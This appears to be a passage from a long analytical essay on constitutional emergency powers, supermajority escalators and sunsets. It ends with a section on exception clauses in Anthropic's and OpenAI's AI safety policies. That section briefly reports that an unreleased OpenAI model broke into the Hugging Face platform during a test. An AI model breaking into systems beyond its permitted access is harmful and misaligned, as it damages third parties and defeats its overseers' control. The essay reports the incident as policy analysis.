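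The improvement after disasters is suspiciously large. On V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, having at least one natural disaster in a year went with a rise of 0.013. Declaring an emergency over a disaster went with a rise of 0.219, about 17 times as much. A declaration can hardly improve democracy that much. Disasters may strike at random, but governments choose whether to declare an emergency over them. More likely, governments that were already opening up were also the ones that handled disasters through formal legal procedures, or a few unusual cases account for the result.

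In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Patrick Peltz of the University of Hamburg found a similar split among consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Democratic decline was associated with emergencies over man-made domestic events, but not with natural disasters.

*Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), is less reassuring about disasters. It reports that repeated disasters make backsliding 1.5 times more likely, and attributes this mainly to emergency measures that are hard to reverse and that get governments used to limiting freedoms. The damage was greater where the state was less able to respond to public grievances, which may explain why Peltz found no damage in consolidated democracies. IGCC's focus on repeated disasters may also matter, since a government that has used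 emergency measures several times has had more chances to get used to them.

So the emergencies most clearly linked to decline are those declared over conflict and unrest, but these are also the cases where it is hardest to tell what the declaration itself did. A civil war can weaken a democracy without any decree, and a leader who wants to crush his opponents is more likely to face mass protests. Such emergencies may do harm, or they may mostly accompany decline that has other causes, and the evidence fits both views.

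### Emergency powers may help to cause crises

An emergency clause may itself make crises more likely, but controlling for crises assumes that they happen independently of the clause. Rooney's *Emergency Powers in Democracies and International Conflict* finds that democracies whose leaders gain strong powers in an emergency are more likely to enter international conflicts, and argues that the prospect of those powers gives leaders a motive to start one.

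Countries that expect wars might also write stronger clauses, so Rooney used the specificity of a country's constitution as an instrumental variable, assuming that it influences the strength of emergency powers but has no other effect on war. The assumption is plausible but hard to verify, since detailed constitutions may come from particular regions or periods with their own patterns of conflict.

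If Rooney is right, a statistical model that controls for conflict will underestimate the harm that emergency clauses do, because it leaves out the harm they cause by encouraging conflict. According to a South Korean appeals court, Yoon tried to provoke conflict with his drone flights over North Korea.

### Whether the wording of the clause matters

*Emergency powers in democratic states* (Rooney 2019) catalogues the formal emergency rules of all democracies from 1800 to 2012. Bjørnskov and Voigt sort 351 constitutions, including those of dictatorships, into six families with similar emergency provisions. On their index, constitutions with looser limits on the executive score higher.

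| Family | Constitutions | Average index | Typical feature | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic security | 94 | 0.36 | Internal security is a ground | Philippines 1973, Venezuela 1999 |
| Middle of the road | 73 | 0.33 | Average on most points | Philippines 1987, Spain 1978 |
| Serious on rights | 45 | 0.26 | Few rights can be suspended | United States 1789, Denmark 1953 |
| Current design | 50 | 0.34 | Vague conditions | Russia 1993, Ukraine 1996 |
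| Strong legislature | 53 | 0.23 | The legislature declares | El Salvador 1983, Hungary 2011 |
| Rights suspenders | 36 | 0.49 | Rights are easy to suspend | France 1958, Ecuador 2008 |

According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, families of emergency constitutions differ in how likely governments are to declare an emergency when a crisis arises, though the evidence on consequences is preliminary. Hungary and El Salvador are reasons not to read the families as a safety ranking. Both belong to the family with the lowest average index, yet in both the ruler's allies filled the legislature and approved years of emergency government. Hungary fits its family badly, however, since its score is about three times the family's average, and Bjørnskov and Voigt say the last two families are less clearly defined than the others. Five democracies have no emergency provisions at all, and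 they do not clearly differ from the democracies that do.

Bjørnskov and Voigt also divide their index into two halves, one measuring how easily a government can declare an emergency and the other how much power it gains by doing so. Using the second half, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) found that more people die in natural disasters where the constitution gives the executive more power in an emergency, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This is surprising, since one would expect extra powers to save lives, and it led them to suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext. Another possible explanation is that badly run states both write generous clauses and handle disasters poorly.

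Guarantees elsewhere in the constitution may not help much. Bjørnskov and Voigt studied media freedom after terrorist attacks and concluded that governments take the opportunity to restrict it, even where the constitution protects it.

Peltz found three things that make abuse less likely: an independent high court, opposition parties able to investigate the government, and the design of the emergency provisions. This fits the argument that a ruler is deterred by the chance that someone will check his declaration. But countries with independent courts and strong oppositions are also healthier democracies in other ways, so some might have come through emergencies safely even with worse provisions.

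Researchers cannot easily identify the dangerous cases from international reporting either. *Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) found that the states that formally derogate from human rights treaties are mostly stable democracies and countries whose courts can hold the executive to account. Such governments have voters and judges to reassure that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. A government that answers to nobody has less reason to file a notice, so a list of derogations will leave out many of the worst emergencies.

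### One route to autocracy among several

*Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026), published by the Israel Democracy Institute in March 2026, compares South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. All five had been democracies for at least 15 years before they declined substantially. The institute's English *Summary* describes three ways emergency government weakened these democracies: leaders used formal emergency powers, used other extraordinary powers to the same effect, and justified ordinary measures with the language of emergency. In Venezuela, for instance, a temporary law passed in 2000 let Hugo Chávez issue 49 decrees.

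The comparison includes only countries that had declined, so it can show how emergencies contribute to decline but not how often they do. The institute says that many democracies have come through emergencies without breaking down, and that regimes can change without emergency powers. In Hungary and Turkey, emergencies sped up a decline that had already begun. Orbán began remaking Hungary's constitution in 2010, several years before the emergencies over migration, the pandemic and Ukraine. Erdoğan's government had tightened its control of Turkey's courts and media before the failed coup of 2016 gave it grounds for a two-year emergency.

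The legal scholars Huq and Ginsburg (2018) similarly argue in *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* that slow erosion of elections, political rights and the rule of law has become a greater risk than rapid collapse. In *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, Huq tentatively concludes that terrorism damages democracy mostly by encouraging a repressive state apparatus and populist politics, rather than through emergency powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments can also use executive decrees as a substitute for declaring an emergency.

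Lührmann and Rooney's own figure points the same way. Treat the whole 75 percent as a yearly effect caused by emergencies, and let f be the share of years that democracies spend under one. The share of all declines due to emergencies is then:

0.75f / (1 + 0.75f)

If democracies spend a fifth of their years under an emergency, emergencies account for 13 percent of democratic declines. If democracies spend half their years under one, the share is 27 percent. Even if every democracy were under an emergency all the time, the share would be only 43 percent. However, the calculation does not distinguish mild declines from complete collapses, and emergencies may account for a larger share of the collapses.

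Nobody seems to have counted how many emergencies end without lasting damage. Bjørnskov and colleagues counted unlawful declarations, but a lawful emergency can do permanent harm and an unlawful one may do little. Still, most emergencies probably end safely. If a democracy had a 50 percent chance of eroding in an emergency year, the 75 percent figure would imply a risk of about 29 percent in each non-emergency year, and few democracies could last long at that rate.

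The pandemic also suggests that democracies survive most emergencies. In early May 2020, 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency. If emergencies usually destroyed democracies, dozens would have fallen within a year or two. The University of Gothenburg's *As many state of emergency declarations during the first wave* reports that governments declared as many states of emergency in the first half of 2020 as in the whole previous decade. Governments were more likely to declare one if others in their region had, which looks more like imitation than a plan to seize power.

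Some damage outlasts the emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries take longer to return to their earlier condition where the executive stood to gain substantially more power from the declaration. Anyone counting harmless emergencies therefore has to follow each country for some years after the government lifts the decree.

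## Supermajority escalators, sunsets and split authority

People who draft an emergency clause cannot know whether its first user will give the powers back, as Ebert did, or keep them, as Marcos did. Scholars and constitution makers have therefore looked for rules that would restrain either kind of leader. The main ones are requiring a larger majority for each successive extension (a supermajority escalator), setting expiry dates (sunsets) and dividing the decisions among several bodies (split authority).

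### Ackerman's emergency constitution

The Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed the best-known escalator in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He expected more attacks like those of 11 September 2001, and thought each would cause a panic that produced another lasting repressive law. He did not think terrorists could destroy an established democracy, so he saw emergency powers as a way to reassure the public and prevent a second attack. He left open whether his escalator would also suit a war.

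The plan has five steps:

1. An attack must actually have killed large numbers of civilians and must threaten to recur. A warning is not enough, because security services can always supply a frightening secret report.
2. The executive may act alone for one week, or for two at most if the legislature is not sitting.
3. A simple majority of the legislature can then continue the emergency for two or three months.
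4. The next two months need 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.
5. If a vote fails, the emergency ends, and courts immediately start hearing the cases of people still in detention.

With two-month periods, the government needs 80 percent support after about six months. Ackerman expects the requirement to change behaviour long before then. A president who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use his powers carefully. Legislators who supported the emergency at first, when opposing it would have looked weak, can later vote no and say they have done their part.

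He also tries to stop a government from letting an emergency lapse and then declaring a new one at the lower threshold, as Trinidad and Tobago's government did in 2026. After a lapse, the required majority would fall in the same two-month steps by which it rose. A government that had just lost an 80 percent vote would have to wait about six months before a simple majority was enough again.

The escalator gives the executive a new reason to hide its mistakes, because the opposition will vote on them. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the majority would choose one. The executive would have to hand over all documents immediately, and the committees would report to the legislature before each vote, in secret session if necessary. In the United States,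 the "opposition" would mean the party that does not hold the presidency, even if it controls Congress.

The plan would mainly let the police detain suspects for 45 to 60 days without the evidence that criminal law normally requires. A prosecutor would have to state the grounds to a judge early on, lawyers could visit regularly, and torture would stay illegal. Once a judge released somebody for lack of evidence, the police could not detain him again under the emergency powers. The government could not censor political speech or change the basic laws that organize the legislature, the courts and the executive.

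Ackerman would have the security services compensate innocent detainees from their own budget. He thinks fairness requires this, and that agencies will sort the innocent from the guilty faster if they bear the cost of delay, though he concedes that they may expect the legislature to cover part of the bill. Past American compensation was much less generous. In 1988 Congress gave each surviving Japanese American internee $20,000, which he calculates was worth $3.36 in 1945 money for each day of a two-year confinement. Compensation could make an honest but careless government more selective, but it would hardly deter a usurper, who would pay with public money.

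### Which governments the escalator would stop

An escalator works only against a government that has fewer votes than the next step requires. The table applies Ackerman's percentages to all the seats in four legislatures.

| Party or alliance | Seats | Share | 60 percent | 70 percent | 80 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orbán's alliance, Hungary, elected 2022 | 135 of 199 | 67.8% | Passes | Fails by 5 | Fails by 25 |
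| Bukele's party, El Salvador, elected 2024 | 54 of 60 | 90% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| African National Congress, South Africa, elected 1999 | 266 of 400 | 66.5% | Passes | Fails by 14 | Fails by 54 |
| Governing party, Trinidad and Tobago, elected 2025 | 26 of 41 | 63.4% | Passes | Fails by 3 | Fails by 7 |

In Hungary the escalator might have ended the Ukraine emergency in 2022 instead of May 2026. Orbán declared the emergency on 24 May 2022, so he would have needed 70 percent from about the end of September. He could have reached that with the six votes of Our Homeland, a small far-right party. But by the end of November he would have needed 80 percent, and even with those votes he would have been 19 short.

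However, Orbán could have abolished a 70 percent requirement with fewer votes than he would have needed to meet it. Amending Hungary's constitution takes two-thirds of all deputies, or 133 votes, and he had 135. A step above the amendment threshold therefore doesn't restrain a government that can amend the constitution, unless the constitution also forbids amendments during an emergency, as Poland's and Romania's do. Even then, a government with two-thirds of the seats could let the emergency lapse, amend the clause and declare a new emergency.

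No step of the escalator would have mattered in El Salvador, where Bukele's party alone has six more votes than the 80 percent rule would require. The opposition has only three deputies, enough for a majority on one small oversight committee but perhaps too few to do the work of several.

A supermajority requirement is equally useless if nearly everyone who votes benefits from the exception. Mondaq's *The Local In The Global* describes an American city whose council needs a two-thirds vote to declare an emergency, and has declared one at virtually every session the author has watched. The declaration lets members skip a second reading and shields the measure from a referendum. The council has used it to approve outdoor drinking areas and tax arrangements for developers.

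### Counting votes or counting seats

The rule must also specify whether the percentage is of votes cast or of all members. The 444 votes for the Enabling Act in March 1933 were 82.5 percent of the votes cast, enough for the last step of the escalator. But they were only 68.6 percent of all 647 members, nine votes short of the 70 percent step. The government had arrested or driven into hiding most of the members who did not vote.

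India's lower house approved Indira Gandhi's emergency with 85 percent of the votes cast, but with the support of less than two-thirds of its roughly 520 seats. Hungary's March 2020 vote, 137 to 53, would also have met a 70 percent threshold based on votes cast but not one based on seats. All three extensions in Mindanao received more than 89 percent of the votes cast.

If the supermajority rule counts all seats, a government gains nothing by arresting opponents, because an absent member has the same effect as one who votes no. The constitution should fix the number of seats used in the count. Otherwise, a government might reduce the total by cancelling its opponents' mandates, much as Göring left out the Communist seats in 1933.

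If all seats are counted, though, an attack that killed or trapped a quarter of the members would block any extension, because the remaining members could not reach 80 percent even if they all voted for it. A clause that counts all seats therefore needs a way to replace missing members quickly, or a smaller body chosen in advance to act for them.

### What the critics said

The law professors Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge replied in the same journal a few months later with *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004). They complain that the plan leaves the emergency powers largely undefined. It is unclear whether Congress would list them beforehand or grant them during the crisis, or whether the president would choose them. They also think it reckless to set aside a body of constitutional law that judges and citizens have built up through long conflict. And they fear that if the emergency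 counts as a separate period outside ordinary law, later generations may forget how officials justified its abuses, and so learn nothing from them.

They also doubt that the plan is constitutional. Congress can suspend habeas corpus only in a rebellion or an invasion. Ackerman insists that a terrorist attack is not a war, which makes it harder for him to argue that it is an invasion.

In *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman (2004) replied that his critics relied too heavily on courts. Judges may or may not protect individual detainees, but they will not stop a president from calling every attack an act of war. Once the public accepts that label, a president can present new invasions as battles in the same war and claim wartime powers indefinitely, because terrorism will never end. A legal state of emergency would give him a less dangerous way to show that he was taking action.

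This is a good reason to have some legal category between crime and war. But it does not address the complaint that the powers are undefined, which I think is the most serious. An escalator limits how long powers last, and a ruler who may do anything for two months can arrest the legislators whose votes he will need in the third month. The ban on altering basic institutions helps, but the plan would also have to protect legislators from detention.

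In *The Priority of Morality* (2004), the Georgetown law professor David Cole objected on moral grounds that a state may not lock people up without a good reason to suspect them merely to calm everybody else. Ackerman had admitted that mass detention would violate the rights of countless innocent people, but he argued that a frightened government will detain them anyway, and that his plan would at least give them a lawyer, an earlier release and some money. That argument is persuasive only if the plan does not lead to more arrests. A legal power to detain on suspicion might well lead to more, because officials who now hesitate would know that they were acting lawfully.

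Cole's objection also exposes a political weakness in the escalator. If nearly all the detainees belong to a small, unpopular group, few legislators may lose votes by extending the emergency. Ackerman recognizes that the escalator would protect Muslims better in Europe than in the United States, because they make up a larger share of the European electorate.

Adrian Vermeule argues in *Self-Defeating Proposals* that the plan is self-defeating because a political system able to enact such careful limits would not need them. If politicians are as prone to panic and partisanship as the plan assumes, they will never pass it.

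The 2004 essay partly answers this by proposing to pass the law during a calm period. Ackerman also thought a president might accept limits in return for a secure power to detain suspects, if the Supreme Court first rejected his claim to detain them on his own authority. A better answer is that India in 1978, the Philippines in 1987 and South Africa in the 1990s all adopted stricter clauses shortly after an abusive government had fallen. Their drafters remembered the abuse and did not know who would govern next, and people in that position can enact limits that their successors would refuse.

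Vermeule's point is stronger against the American version of the plan. Ackerman accepts that a constitutional amendment has no chance and proposes a statute instead, but a later Congress can change a statute by ordinary legislation. A president who needed 60 percent of both houses and had only 55 could ask his supporters to rewrite the rule, if they could get past the Senate's delaying procedures. Under the escalator, they would still have to do this openly, and some of them might lose their seats as a result.

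### When a minority ends an emergency too soon

At the 80 percent step, just over a fifth of the legislature can end an emergency that everyone else considers necessary. Ackerman welcomes this, because he expects most legislators to vote to extend the emergency if attacks continue. He is assuming that the minority wants the state to survive. After the German election of September 1930, Nazis and Communists held 184 of the Reichstag's 577 seats, or 32 percent. Under Ackerman's scheme, these two parties, which both hoped to destroy the republic, could together have blocked every extension from the 70 percent step onwards.

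A loyal opposition might also demand concessions in return for its votes. It may ask for the release of detainees, which would be a useful check, but it may equally ask for money for its own districts.

Ackerman himself warns against ending emergency powers too early. Poland's constitution allows a state of emergency for 90 days, with a single extension of 60. He objects that the powers then expire even if the emergency continues, and that such a gap between law and reality "is an invitation to lawlessness". An 80 percent rule creates the same gap if a hostile minority blocks a needed extension. He would accept an escalator that rises more slowly and stops at a lower majority, and says that almost any escalator would be better than none.

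Another solution would be to require the largest majorities only for the most dangerous powers. A government could keep border controls or emergency spending with a simple majority but need 80 percent to go on detaining people without charge. Canada's Emergencies Act already sets different renewal deadlines for different kinds of emergency. Parliament must vote every 30 days to extend a public order emergency, but only every 120 days to extend a war emergency.

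### South Africa's 60 percent rule

According to Ackerman, South Africa's 1996 constitution was the first to include a supermajority escalator. Section 37 allows a declaration of emergency when war, insurrection, disaster or a similar danger threatens the life of the nation. The declaration lasts at most 21 days. The National Assembly can then extend it by up to three months at a time, with a majority of its members for the first extension and 60 percent of them for each one after that. The drafters remembered how the apartheid government had ruled through repeated emergencies. Section 37 also lets the courts decide whether a declaration is valid.

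There are only two steps, so a party with 240 of the 400 seats could continue an emergency for as long as it liked. The African National Congress won 266 seats in 1999, enough to do this alone, but only 159 in 2024, so it would now need at least 81 votes from other parties. How much a fixed percentage restrains a government therefore depends on how many seats the governing party holds.

No South African government appears to have used section 37. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, ministers declared a state of disaster under an ordinary statute, the Disaster Management Act. The Act did not let them suspend constitutional rights outright, but they used it to impose a curfew and ban tobacco sales. A minister could extend the state of disaster one month at a time without a vote in parliament, and it lasted just over two years. The Act was thus a substitute for the emergency clause, much like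 the antidumping rules in trade. An escalator in the constitution will achieve little if a statute offers similar powers on easier terms.

### Who declares and who acts

In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino take the Roman dictatorship as the model for constitutional emergency powers. A central feature of the dictatorship was that those who declared the emergency did not exercise the powers themselves. They add that established democracies now seldom use constitutional emergency powers and prefer to give the executive special powers through ordinary legislation, as South Africa's experience illustrates.

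Ackerman explains that the Roman separation worked because the consul could not appoint himself dictator and would be outranked by whomever he appointed, so he had good reason to resist an unnecessary appointment. (Ackerman also believed that no dictator served more than six months, which Wilson's later research contradicts.) A modern separation works in the same way only if the body that declares the emergency loses something by doing so. When one party controls both the cabinet and parliament, neither body has a reason to refuse the other.

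West Germany's emergency laws of 1968 divide authority more carefully. For an armed attack from outside, or an imminent threat of one, they created a "state of defence":

- The government must ask for it. The Bundestag, the elected chamber, declares it by two-thirds of the votes cast, which must also be a majority of all members.
- The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, must agree.
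- The chancellor takes command of the armed forces.
- The two chambers can end the state of defence at any time, and the government has no veto.
- If the Bundestag cannot meet, a joint committee of 48 members from both chambers takes its place. No member of the federal government may sit on it.

The Bundesrat's role is the part of this arrangement closest to the Roman model. In a state of defence, the federal government can give orders to the states and legislate on matters normally left to them. The state governments, which the Bundesrat represents, would therefore lose power, and opposition parties usually run some of them.

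Other rules address particular failures of the Weimar Republic. Nobody can dissolve the Bundestag during a state of defence, so a chancellor could not have parliament dissolved as Brüning did in July 1930. If the Bundestag's term runs out during the emergency, it stays in office until six months after the emergency ends. The joint committee may not amend or suspend the constitution. The full parliament still can, but only with two-thirds of all members of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat. This is stricter than the test Hitler met in 1933, which counted only the deputies present.

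Ackerman criticizes the German rules because the state of defence has no time limit. It continues until both chambers vote to end it, so a majority in either chamber can prolong it by doing nothing. Separate provisions for internal unrest let the government deploy the armed forces on its own decision, but it must withdraw them if either chamber demands it. Germany has never declared a state of defence, so these safeguards, like India's, remain untested.

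### Proposals from 2026

The American proposals of 2026 rely on sunsets. The legal scholars Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin wrote a chapter on emergency powers for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Its abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), calls for new legislation together with strong judicial review that does not defer to the president. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), Somin complains that presidents have tried to turn powers meant for unexpected crises into unlimited authority.

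EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) summarizes the terms. A national emergency would expire after 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress was in session, unless Congress passed a new law to continue it. Measures under IEEPA, the economic emergency law, would expire after 30 or 60 days. Courts could examine whether there was an "unusual and extraordinary threat". Others have suggested different periods. The Brennan Center favours 30 days, as Somin did in a post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), and the Cato Institute proposed 20 days in 2022, followed by yearly votes.

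The number of days matters less than what happens if Congress does nothing. At present, an emergency continues for as long as the president renews it, whereas under the proposal it would end unless majorities in both houses voted to keep it. The House's refusal to count calendar days in March 2025 protected the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs, but would have ended them if they had expired automatically.

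The Senate's debate rules might make this sunset work much like an escalator. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 senators, so an extension after two weeks would need 60 percent, while Ackerman would still require only a simple majority at that point. Congress could avoid this with a fast-track procedure, and probably should, since a minority of senators could otherwise end emergency powers in the third week of a real emergency.

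A second difficulty is the number of votes. The United States had 51 national emergencies in force on 5 November 2026, according to a Brennan Center count cited by EconoTimes. If Congress had to renew each one every year, it would vote on almost one a week, and would soon combine them all in a single bill and pass it without reading it. It would do better to move the old sanctions programmes into permanent laws with their own limits, and keep the short deadline for new emergencies.

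Laws that legislatures pass in response to a crisis also need sunsets, but these can be longer because the legislature has already approved the powers. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* suggests four to five years. It cites the 2001 and 2002 authorizations to use military force, which had no expiry date and were still available to presidents two decades later. The drawback of a four- to five-year period is that the powers last through at least one election.

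Fiji's 2026 draft constitution tries to split authority over emergencies. FBC News reports that the prime minister can currently declare an emergency on the recommendation of the police commissioner and the military commander. The draft would give that decision to the cabinet, on the recommendation of the National Security Council. This would remove the formal role of the military commander, whose army has carried out several coups. But the cabinet would both declare the emergency and use the emergency powers, and a council that includes ministers is unlikely to restrain it.

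The draft does more to separate the power to end an emergency from the power to declare one. Parliament would still have to confirm the declaration soon after it was made, but the House of Representatives could now end the emergency or cancel individual regulations. The High Court could also end the emergency once circumstances no longer justified it. Such a court could help where the government controls parliament, provided that the court already exists and the government cannot replace its judges.

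The draft would let parliament's term run for up to 12 extra months during an emergency, which works against the other provisions. The members who can end the emergency might keep their seats longer by letting it continue. Ackerman would allow at most one six-month delay, with 80 percent approval. Fiji could adopt a similar threshold.

### What each device leaves open

All these devices depend on a legislature or court that can still meet. They also need to cover ordinary statutes that grant similar powers, or governments will use those statutes instead.

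| Device | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supermajority escalator | One party renews without end, as in Hungary | A party with more than 80 percent, as in El Salvador; a hostile minority that ends a needed emergency |
| Percentage of all seats | A government arrests opponents to win the vote, as in 1933 | Members whom an attack has killed or cut off |
| Higher threshold for a new declaration after a lapse | A government restarts the clock, as in Trinidad and Tobago | A second real crisis soon after the first |
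| Automatic expiry without a legislative vote | A president renews alone, as in the United States | A friendly majority, or one bill that renews everything |
| Opposition control of oversight | The executive hides its mistakes | An opposition too small to do the work |
| Compensation for innocent detainees | Careless mass arrests | A ruler who does not mind spending public money |
| A separate body that declares the emergency | The executive declares it for its own benefit | One party that controls both bodies |
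| No dissolution or amendment during an emergency | A ruler removes parliament or rewrites the constitution, as in Weimar and the Philippines | Amendment after a lapse; soldiers who close the building anyway |

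## Exceptions in AI laws and company safety commitments

A constitutional emergency clause usually frees a government from limits so that it can impose new ones on everyone else. The rules for advanced AI use separate provisions for these two purposes. Some release a developer or a state from a restraint, for instance by letting a company relax its safeguards when a competitor has none. Others let an authority impose a restraint, such as an order to shut a model down. A false alarm puts a poorly protected system into use under the first kind of provision and takes a safe one out of use under the second. Company policies and European law already contain provisions of the first kind.

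### How Anthropic's exception became the rule

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) describes the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund also read the old policy as a commitment to pause.

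The 2023 version already contained an emergency clause. Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions substantially if a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. The October 2024 version included a broader exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer posed a serious risk to the world because it was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge how high that risk was and to press the US government to regulate. The footnote did not require it to consult a government first.

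Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped the unilateral pledge. The company's main reason was that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. But Anthropic also said that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge as a precaution, before any emergency.

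Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still commits the company to delay its work in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. The term roughly means models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that appear to be doubling the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
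- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, or if Anthropic cannot tell how careful its competitors are. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information. This reverses the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to pause unless an exception applied, whereas now it has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals. Anthropic (2026) has clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances, but it has not committed to do so.

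The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other developers would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. This requirement splits authority modestly, because the trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. When Anthropic relies on the argument about other developers, the report must explain how the company compared itself with competitors and what it did to encourage regulation. Anthropic may redact trade secrets and other sensitive material, but must disclose that it has done so. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or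 when the trust asks for it.

None of this has an end date. The company must justify itself again in each report, but a poor justification does not bring back the old pledge.

Anthropic can also change the policy itself fairly easily. The chief executive and the scaling officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company publishes it by the day it takes effect. Amendment is so easy that a company hardly needs an emergency clause. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later, Anthropic released its first model under that standard. It said the main danger was large numbers of users misusing the model, not theft by a few employees. That may well be right, but the company changed the rule just before it had to comply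 with it. Other amendments have tightened the policy, including one in April 2026 that gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. If a model has a High capability, which significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If a model has a Critical capability, which creates a new kind of threat, the safeguards must also be in place during development.

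OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

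These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which set no minimum. But the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which gives advice, and can act without it. The board can reverse a decision, but no outsider has to confirm what the rival did. The adjustment has no end date, and OpenAI does not have to restore its safeguards if the rival improves or withdraws its model.

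OpenAI may not need the clause, because its advisory group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI announcing an adjustment. OpenAI does publish its reasons for major deployments, sometimes with redactions, so the comparison might still become public. The ordinary assessment is thus an easier substitute for the clause, like the antidumping rules in trade. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, 2025) goes further, comparing what the framework permits with what it claims and reaching the conclusion stated in its title.

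OpenAI is now replacing the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports two causes. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company's forthcoming model Astra seemed close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still applying the 2025 version when its *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI did require stronger safeguards for Astra, including monitoring that adds about 20 percent to computing costs. But it had to work out what a Critical model needed while building one, much as Weimar's governments used Article 48 without the law that was supposed to settle its details.

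### When every developer can blame the others

The companies' argument has some force. If a careful developer stops for a year and a careless one does not, the most advanced models at the end of the year may be the less safe ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first.

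The difficulty is that every developer can point to a rival that might not stop, and its own refusal to stop then gives that rival a reason to continue. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi makes the related objection that Anthropic's racing induces other companies to race.

Two companies cannot each be safer than the other, so OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival should prevent a downward spiral, but only if both measure safety in the same way. Suppose two companies make this promise, both have safeguards worth 80 on some scale, and each underrates the other's by 10 points. Each thinks its rival is at 70 and lowers its own safeguards to 71. Each then thinks the rival is at 61 and drops to 62. After four rounds both are at 44, and neither believes it has broken its promise. Each step may also seem to add little to the overall risk, because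 the previous step has already raised it.

Errors of this kind are likely, because companies keep much of their security and testing private. Even capability is hard to compare. OpenAI has proposed a shared measure based on how well a model predicts text, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits the scores are difficult to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's scores. The company said that it had paused training in September 2026 without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. If it doesn't know that, it would struggle to "rigorously confirm" that a rival's safeguards are worse.

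That pause is also the best evidence against the critics, because it shows that a developer can hold back while its competitors carry on. OpenAI acknowledged a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But both companies chose when to stop and can choose when to resume. Ebert also gave his emergency powers back, but that did not make Article 48 safe for his successor to use.

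OpenAI now wants common standards so that developers who take more precautions do not fall behind. Such standards would be better than letting each company judge its rivals, but InfoCom notes that OpenAI does not say who would enforce them.

### Three exceptions in the EU AI Act

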